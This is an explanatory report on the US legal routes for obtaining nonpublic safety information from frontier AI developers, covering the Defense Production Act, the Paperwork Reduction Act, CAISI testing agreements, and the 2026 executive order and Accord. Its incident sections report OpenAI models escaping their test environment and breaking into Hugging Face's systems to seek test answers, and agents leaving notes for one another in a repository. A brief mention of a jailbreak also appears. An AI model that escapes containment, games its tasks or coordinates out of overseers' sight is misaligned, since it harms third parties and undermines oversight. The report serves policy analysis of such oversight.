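# Legal constraints on governments gathering nonpublic information from AI developers

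## What governments want to know, and the steps a request passes through

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They hold a lot of nonpublic information about what their models can do, how those models have failed and what the companies plan to build next. Governments want some of it because an official who first learns of a dangerous capability on the day a product launches has no time to prepare. In the United States, several older bodies of law determine whether officials may ask sooner, whether a company must answer and who may see the reply. Congress wrote most of them to address other problems, such as needless federal forms, leaked business secrets and price-fixing.

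### Five kinds of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what developers could report into three groups: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. It proposes sending the first group only to governments, because it is commercially sensitive, and sharing the other two with governments, other developers and outside experts. For legal purposes, dividing the information into five kinds is more useful, because the kinds differ in who holds them, how soon they go out of date and what an official could use them to decide.

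The first kind of information governments want is the results of capability and safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer systems on its own. Testing that deliberately looks for such flaws is called red-teaming. The staff who run the tests have the results, as do any outside testers the company has hired. Each result describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. Further training or better tools can change it, so a result several months old may describe a model that nobody uses any more. With recent results, officials can ask for more testing or warn the people who defend likely targets. Kolt and colleagues give the example of national security experts who receive a report of new cyber or biological capabilities and propose further evaluations.

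Information about incidents, in which a model causes harm or nearly does, goes out of date fastest, because the first decisions it informs, how to contain the damage and whom to warn, are made within hours or days. It is also less obvious who holds it. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the models, with their safeguards removed, through roughly 900 tests of whether a model can turn a known software bug into a working attack. Tom's Hardware reported that the models escaped their test environment to look for the answers. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models, one of them unreleased, as the source on 21 July. Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the agent had operated for over a week before OpenAI realised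 what had happened, and that the FBI had heard about the intrusion well before then.

A duty to report incidents would have produced nothing from OpenAI in that week, because the company did not yet know about the incident. It could have produced a report earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the company's own technical report, according to which OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. This is the argument for asking about near misses, which Kolt and colleagues list, as well as harm already done.

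Information about training plans and computing power concerns models that do not exist yet. A company's leaders and senior researchers know what they intend to train and when, and data centre owners know part of this too. Training schedules can change in weeks, much faster than the buildings and chips. Officials would use the information to decide which tests to build and how many specialists to hire before the next generation of models arrives. It is also the information competitors would most like to see.

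A narrower question is how well a developer secures its model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The company's security staff know how well they guard the weights, though an intelligence agency may know more about who is trying to steal them. A general description of the defences stays accurate for months, but a report of an unpatched vulnerability is of little use after a few days. Governments would use this information to decide whether to help protect the company or press it to protect itself. An accurate description would also help a thief, so developers have reason to ask how secure the government's own systems are. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs.

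Finally, there is the use of models inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model generates user reports, outside research and press coverage, and that a model used only by its maker's employees generates none of these. Such a model may also be riskier to run. Developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them alter experimental code or start training runs. Only the developer knows this, and the facts change continuously, since no release date forces the company to settle on a finished version. In Kwon and Casper's comparison of state laws as of January 2026, California and New York both asked for quarterly summaries of internal use, and neither defined which changes between two summaries call for an update. (For incidents the deadlines were much shorter, 15 days in California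 and 72 hours in New York.)

Officials would use such information to decide whether oversight should begin before release, as it does for drugs, whose makers submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in obtaining it, because regulators need to know that an internal system exists before they can demand information about it.

### The 2023 reporting order and what followed

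Readers need four legal terms to follow what the US government has tried so far. A statute is a law that Congress passes. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency writes using power granted by a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. An executive order is the President's instruction to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot by itself give them new powers over a private company, and the next President can cancel it. Compulsory process is a legal demand, such as a subpoena or an order, that carries a penalty for refusal.

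The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The reports had to cover

- training activities under way or planned, and how the company protected them;
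- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The order therefore listed three of the five kinds of information, but did not list incidents or internal use separately.

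The reporting requirement drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute for steering industry towards national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces the duty mainly to section 705, under which the President may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024. According to the survey, an indefinite reporting duty was unusual, because Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of defence-related industries, the last of them on AI in 1994. Later in 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, which by LawAI's account asked companies for little more than an e-mail or two every few months.

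President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among dozens of others and directed two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. The Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, three days later. The revocation ended the instruction to use section 705 on AI developers, but neither order changed section 705 itself, which only Congress can amend.

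Federal interest returned in 2026, beginning with voluntary measures. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, early access to their models, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*. On 2 June the President signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary scheme for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Two days later, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require transparency reporting from large developers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

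The Hugging Face breach came next, along with disclosures of other containment failures by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. At a Washington event that LawAI (2026) co-hosted on 24 August, its managing director for US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal use. The 2023 order had no heading for either kind of information. State officials acted without waiting for Congress. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported an ordinary subpoena, issued to one company after the incidents.

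### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a federal official wants to know what the six largest US developers have found when testing their unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. The official sends each company the same twenty questions and wants answers within 30 days. The official might ask which models the company has tested for the ability to exploit software flaws, what the best result was, and whether the safeguards were on at the time.

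Nearly every detail of this request has legal consequences, even though a competent analyst could draft the questions in an afternoon and the companies already have most of the answers on file. Asking all six companies identical questions can trigger the law on federal surveys. The companies compete with one another, so one company's answers may be valuable to the other five. Because the models are unreleased, the answers may be trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon may also be too dangerous to keep in an ordinary file.

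Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for test results, which stay useful for some weeks. It would be far too long for an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face and both companies' public accounts of it all came within eleven days.

The request passes through seven steps.

1. Choose whether to ask or to compel. Hardly any law governs the choice itself, since an agency may generally put questions to a willing company on matters within its mission.
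2. Find a power, if the official means to compel. Only a statute can supply one, and for frontier AI the usual candidate is section 705 of the DPA.
3. Clear the questions. The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons.
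4. Respect constitutional limits. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and the Fifth requires compensation when government takes private property.
5. Receive and protect the answers. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to agency records unless an exemption applies, such as Exemption 4 for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
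6. Share them. The Trade Secrets Act applies here too, along with any promises the agency made to the company, and antitrust law limits what competing developers may tell one another.
7. Classify them if needed. A presidential order on national security information governs most classification, which restricts material to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

An official who asks for voluntary answers can skip the second step but not the third, because the PRA also covers voluntary questions. A request to six companies may still meet the PRA's threshold of ten, because the rules for counting involve more than the number of companies asked.

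It can also be unclear whether a government is asking or compelling. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate With Government* reports that a senior Defense Department official threatened in October 2026 to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative companies. After such a threat, a developer's lawyers may not treat a formally voluntary request as voluntary.

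### Three ways a rule can hinder

Some rules stop government from asking for information, most clearly the PRA. *The Paperwork Reduction Act Doesn't Reduce Paperwork* (Meyers, 2026) describes the law's aim as sparing citizens and businesses from supplying information the government does not truly need. But approval normally takes many months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Truman's Bureaucrats* (2025), and the official in the hypothetical case has only one month. Missing or doubtful legal authority also stops an official who wants to compel disclosure. A May 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any part of the DPA. That doubt applies less to twenty written questions, which are closer to what section 705 has traditionally covered than a demand for the model itself would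 be.

Other rules leave the official free to ask but make developers reluctant to answer. A company's lawyers will ask whether a candid reply could reach a rival through FOIA or be used as evidence in an investigation. These worries have some basis. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported a September 2026 lawsuit by a nonprofit seeking information about the federal review of frontier models. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the November elections, told companies to expect more inquiries from Congress and to check that any voluntary commitment matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A lawyer who follows that advice will check all twenty answers against everything the company has said elsewhere, which takes time and tends to make the answers shorter. Compulsory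 process does not remove the reluctance, since a company can still answer narrowly or go to court.

After a developer answers, other rules may keep the information from people who need it. Suppose one of the six developers tells the agency that asked that its model can break widely used hospital software. The hospitals and the other five developers still don't know. Trade secret law may prevent the agency from passing the report on, and if the report were classified, engineers without a clearance could not see it. Developers could tell one another directly, but LawAI's survey of existing powers attributes the lack of such cooperation on safety to their fear of antitrust enforcement.

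A rule that helps at one step can hinder at another. A firm promise of secrecy makes a developer more willing to answer, but it also keeps the hospitals from seeing the answer. The steps also need different remedies. Exempting the twenty questions from the PRA would save the official months, but it would not reassure a company worried about FOIA.

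## Asking developers to share information voluntarily

By December 2026, US officials had three ongoing ways to learn about frontier models without compelling developers to share information. The Commerce Department was testing models under agreements with individual developers, a June executive order had set up early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and six companies had signed safety pledges at the White House in September. Developers could legally decline any of these arrangements. But in June the Commerce Department restricted one developer's newest models so broadly that the company switched them off, and critics argue that refusing has been risky ever since.

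### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and signs a separate agreement with each developer. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), these memoranda let the institute receive major new models before and after their public release. Its staff would study the risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with their British counterparts.

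Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), CAISI had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

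Officials learn more from this testing than from any questionnaire, because CAISI's staff can design a test and watch the result, whereas a written answer is the company's own account of its own test. But NIST did not break down the figure of 40 by company or model, so CAISI may have seen nearly every important release, or many versions of a few. Money also limits the work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, against the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it needs to carry out the Action Plan.

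NIST's two announcements leave out the confidentiality terms, which determine whether CAISI may pass a result to an official in another department. Evaluators from other agencies take part, which suggests that CAISI shares some results, but a developer could have negotiated limits. The announcements also deal almost entirely with access to models, and neither mentions incidents, training plans or the developer's own test records. CAISI cannot penalize a company that declines to sign, or one that signs and then withholds a model.

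### Early access under the June order

The second arrangement began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, that announcement started the process that led to Executive Order 14409. The President signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of departments 60 days to build a benchmark and a framework.

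The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company may therefore not know in advance whether its model qualifies, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients.

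Through the framework, which is voluntary, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

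Under the order's wording, the 30 days count back from release to the trusted partners, which comes before public release. Press accounts usually count them back from public release instead. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the terms.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves their wording to negotiation, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise it before opting in. The wording matters because, under a standard clause, no one can enforce the order in court against the United States. A developer that wants a remedy for a leak must find it in its agreement or in some other law.

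Section 3 ends with a rule that it may not be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. The text is narrower, because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence. A later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the power to control exports.

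### What is known of the August framework

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration went through the framework with developers at the White House on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Outsiders know the contents only from unnamed people and press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as covering models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the second and third conditions.

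Officials from several agencies run the review, and no single agency is in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access is also limited. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff may have to stop or reduce their use of the model. If so, the framework affects internal use.

Two of the reported terms narrow what the government can learn. Companies are to submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The later version better shows what customers will get, but by the time it exists, the developer may have been using earlier versions for months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. As Nolan pointed out, that would exempt the Chinese releases that most worry Washington. It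 would also exempt an American developer's open-weight model, even though nobody can recall one after its release.

A review tied to a launch can miss a lot, as events in July showed before the framework existed. According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The break-in at Hugging Face came that weekend. OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour behind it to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A pre-launch review of GPT-5.6 did not oblige the company to tell officials about those notes.

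### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from both the team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

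The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the President's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline.

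No reported term requires the audit results to go to the government, either. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and the roadmap is the only item on the December list that is due to be announced. An official could ask to see an audit report, but the company could refuse. The audits may still help officials later, since a subpoena or statute could require the company to hand over a written report. A cautious company might therefore ask its auditor to write less down.

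The signatories face no enforcement either. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, but CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that outsiders can inspect a fair amount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that its text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Think tank opinion was mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, described the Accord as in many ways a positive step that left questions open. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected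 that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is the more serious one for a government that wants information, because a company that sets the scope of an audit also decides which facts the auditor can see.

### Whether a developer can say no

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department used national security export controls. US export law also covers technology shared with a foreigner inside the country (a "deemed export"). The ban applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the ban covered Anthropic's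 foreign employees. The company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

Axios traced the decision to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had flagged. Officials and developers had no shared scale for judging when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify intervention. One person familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

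Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. While the controls were in place, Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity safeguards and wider cooperation with the government among the things Anthropic agreed to. These commitments went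 beyond those Anthropic had made in 2024, when it was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement.

The Center for American Progress argues that the episode in effect turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system. Most of its evidence concerns OpenAI. On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the launch in this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The full launch followed in July, after press reports that the administration had approved it. Some critics on the right agree with the Center. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the coming framework as a "de facto licensing regime" worked out in private, in comments that Nolan quoted. Ropes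 & Gray predicted, more mildly, that companies that stay out of a voluntary scheme may face informal pressure once their rivals have joined.

The administration rejects this account. The White House told reporters that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, according to Axios, and its science office said in June that sharing was voluntary and that it was not overseeing all new models. Altman called the process "very productive" after the release.

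The evidence that the government pressured OpenAI is circumstantial but fairly strong. No one has published a threat made to OpenAI in June, and the company had been giving the government access to its models since 2024, so it might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. The controls on Anthropic may also have had a sound basis, as even the Center for American Progress acknowledges. Still, OpenAI changed its preferred launch plan at the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best products to the government's controls. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so other companies could also see the controls as a consequence of quarrelling with the administration. By October, a senior Defense official was explicitly threatening uncooperative developers with export controls.

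Pressure has a serious weakness as a way to gather information, however, because officials need to know that something is wrong before they can threaten anyone over it. In June they knew because Amazon had raised the alarm, but an outsider is unlikely to do so about a model used only in-house. Keeping the rules secret weakens pressure further, since a developer that cannot read them in full has to guess how much disclosure will satisfy the government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision not to publish them "baffling".

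### Twenty questions in thirty days

The official with twenty questions for six developers would do best to start with CAISI. If its staff have recently tested one of the unreleased models, they may already know how well it exploits software flaws with its safeguards off, and could share that within days if the agreement permits. Their answers to some questions would be better than the company's. But CAISI can report only on the models it has received, and neither of NIST's announcements names Meta or Nvidia. If either is among the six, the official may have to start without CAISI's help.

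The June order would help less. It covers cyber capabilities, not biological weapons, and applies only when a developer has a model near launch and chooses to submit it. A full-length review would also take up the official's entire 30 days. The Accord would produce nothing in time, because if the official wrote to the companies in December 2026, some would have barely hired their auditors.

That leaves writing to the companies, which is quick in principle, although the questions may still need clearance under the PRA. Some would probably reply within the month. A developer that wanted to cooperate without revealing much would have plenty of room:

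- It could take "unreleased models" to mean those with a launch date and omit the ones that only its employees use.
- It could report results with the safeguards on, which may look much better than results with them off.
- It could describe the final version and say nothing of a checkpoint that alarmed its own testers.
- It could answer accurately on day 30 and stay silent about a worse result on day 31.

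Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when the company didn't have to answer, but giving an incomplete answer generally is not, unless another law requires the company to disclose the rest.

Careful drafting would close some of these gaps. The official could define "model" to include checkpoints and internal versions, ask for results with and without safeguards, and have each company list the questions it declines to answer. A refusal is informative when five competitors have answered the same question. CAISI could then check one or two replies by running the tests itself, if the developer provides the model. These steps work best with companies that have little to hide. The developer with the most alarming result has the most to lose by reporting it, since it could face a delayed launch or controls like those of June, and it can leave that answer blank.

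## Finding a legal power to compel an answer

A developer can legally leave a voluntary question unanswered. To require an answer, an official needs a statute, because a federal agency can demand only the information Congress has allowed it to demand. A department's responsibility for national security does not by itself entitle it to a company's test results. Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report those results, so the official has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

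Three bodies have powers that might be used to compel an answer. The Commerce Department can send compulsory surveys under section 705 of the DPA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer questions for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can also serve a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, when it investigates possible violations. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without a statute because their power comes from the Constitution.

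| | DPA survey | FTC 6(b) order | FTC investigative demand | Congressional subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess whether industry can support national defence | Study companies' business and practices | Investigate possible unfair or deceptive practices | Inform legislation and oversight |
| Reach | Anyone connected with the industry under study | Most companies engaged in commerce | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | Anyone with information in the committee's field |
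| Time to answer | Commerce chooses | 45 days in recent AI studies | FTC chooses | Committee chooses |
| Penalty | Fine up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Daily fine, starting 30 days after a default notice | Contempt, once a court has ordered compliance | Up to a year in prison for contempt of Congress |
| Confidentiality | Leaking is a crime | FTC may not publish trade secrets | Exempt from FOIA | Committee may publish |

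### What section 705 allows

Section 705 in the consolidated text of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 2025) allows the President to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person", which includes companies. The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that the President may use these powers to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

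The section also has two conditions. A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition gives the official with twenty questions a legal reason to check with CAISI first, which also saves time. CAISI may already hold test results for some of the six companies' models, and Commerce should not use section 705 to collect the same facts again.

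Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, uses the power to conduct surveys under part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

1. BIS settles the scope and purpose, and confirms that the questions fit the DPA and do not duplicate data it can already get.
2. It sends each company a letter that explains the survey and sets a deadline.
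3. The company must send a "complete and adequate" response by that date. If BIS asked for specifics and the company supplies only totals, the response counts as noncompliant.
4. A company that needs longer can ask for an extension, generally of no more than two weeks. The original deadline stands until BIS agrees to move it.
5. If the company does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company defies that too, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

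Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but an executive would take the prison term seriously.

A developer that hired an outside firm to test a model under a non-disclosure agreement can't use the agreement as a reason not to answer, because the BIS rules state that the duty to answer overrides it. Section 707 of the DPA protects the company from damages for complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. BIS can also survey the outside firm, since the rules cover anyone who consults or advises on the technology under study. BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could excuse a new laboratory but none of the six largest developers.

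In return, BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Section 705(d) forbids publication or disclosure unless the President, or the Commerce under secretary who now holds that power, determines that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. This is stronger protection than an agency can usually promise in a voluntary exchange. The exception is broad enough to allow a warning to hospitals about a dangerous model, but a senior official has to make the determination first.

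### The 2024 survey and the rule that followed

Commerce has used this power on frontier developers once. In January 2024, BIS sent a one-off survey to selected AI companies (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS gave few details at the time about what companies had to report.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the survey recurring. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS about any sufficiently large training run it planned for the next six months, and about plans to build or acquire a sufficiently large computing cluster. BIS would then have sent questions, with answers due in 30 days, and could have sent clarifying questions due in 7. It would have had to ask about red-team results and the security of model weights, but it could also have asked about other topics, such as near misses or internal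 use, without a new rule each time.

The reporting schedule was better suited to collecting test results than to responding to emergencies. A company that decided on a new training run just after a quarterly deadline could have waited almost three months to report it, then taken up to 30 days to answer BIS's first questions. Even so, the answers would often have arrived before the model was finished.

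The companies' objections were mostly practical. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of what it sent. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and a limit on what BIS could do with the answers. According to Bullock, no leading developer challenged compulsory reporting itself, perhaps because the developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

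BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it, and the proposal never took effect. Bullock had expected some version to survive unless the next administration changed policy. Section 705 and the part 702 rules remained, so Commerce could send another one-off survey without a new regulation, but a permanent schedule would need one. Section 709 of the DPA requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, though an agency can issue a temporary one sooner if it finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make waiting impracticable.

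BIS still conducts surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Defense Department announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to 3D printing for defence. A survey of six AI companies would be much smaller.

### Can a production law reach safety tests?

Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress passed the DPA to get tanks and ammunition built during the Korean War, which is very different from asking a software company about the dangers of its product. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation made this argument in its comment on the 2024 rule, calling the DPA an "emergency" statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have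 stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. George H.W. Bush, who signed a renewal of the law, remarked in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

The reply is that Congress did much of the stretching itself. Section 702 now defines "national defense" to include homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", along with military and energy production. Homeland security in turn includes efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism. Nothing in section 705 requires a declared emergency. LawAI considers the argument that the DPA covers only production, and the argument that it needs an emergency, legally dubious. Bullock quotes James Baker, a former federal judge who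 wrote about the DPA and AI in 2021: "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong." (Baker also predicted that using it on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".)

Bullock also points to past uses of the DPA far from the arms industry. Its use to supply natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 suggests that the government has long read the Act broadly. The blocking of Chinese acquisitions of American semiconductor companies is weaker evidence, because Congress put the review of foreign investment in a separate section of the Act with its own purpose and rules.

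Even under a broad definition of national defence, the information must also serve the administration of the DPA. The Act's main tools are priority for government contracts, financial support for producers, and voluntary agreements between companies. A developer could argue that knowing whether its model can help design a pathogen serves none of these. BIS's answer in 2024 relied on the provision for industry studies. BIS expected military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software to come to depend on the most capable models, so it argued that the government needed to know whether developers could supply safe and reliable ones.

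That argument is stronger for some of the twenty questions than for others. The armed forces might want to use a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and a test of that ability measures an industrial capability quite directly. Help with biological weapons is a hazard with little defence use, so questions about it have to be justified by homeland security, or by the need to know whether the safeguards are reliable enough for a model the government depends on.

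A developer's lawyers would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before they accept that an agency holds a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act to push the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious of an agency that found a sweeping new power in an old statute, especially one that Congress had repeatedly declined to grant. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the President's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. A president invoking national security therefore cannot assume that the doctrine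 will not apply.

Parts of this apply closely to AI reporting. The DPA is old, its use on AI safety is new, and Congress has considered transparency bills for frontier developers without passing one. But section 705 expressly grants the power the official needs, which is to obtain information from companies. Answering twenty questions does not change what a developer may build or sell, and it costs far less than reorganising the electricity industry. The doctrine would have little force unless a court treated the questionnaire as disguised regulation. A court could do that more easily if the reporting scheme were permanent, or if Commerce used the answers to decide which models could be released.

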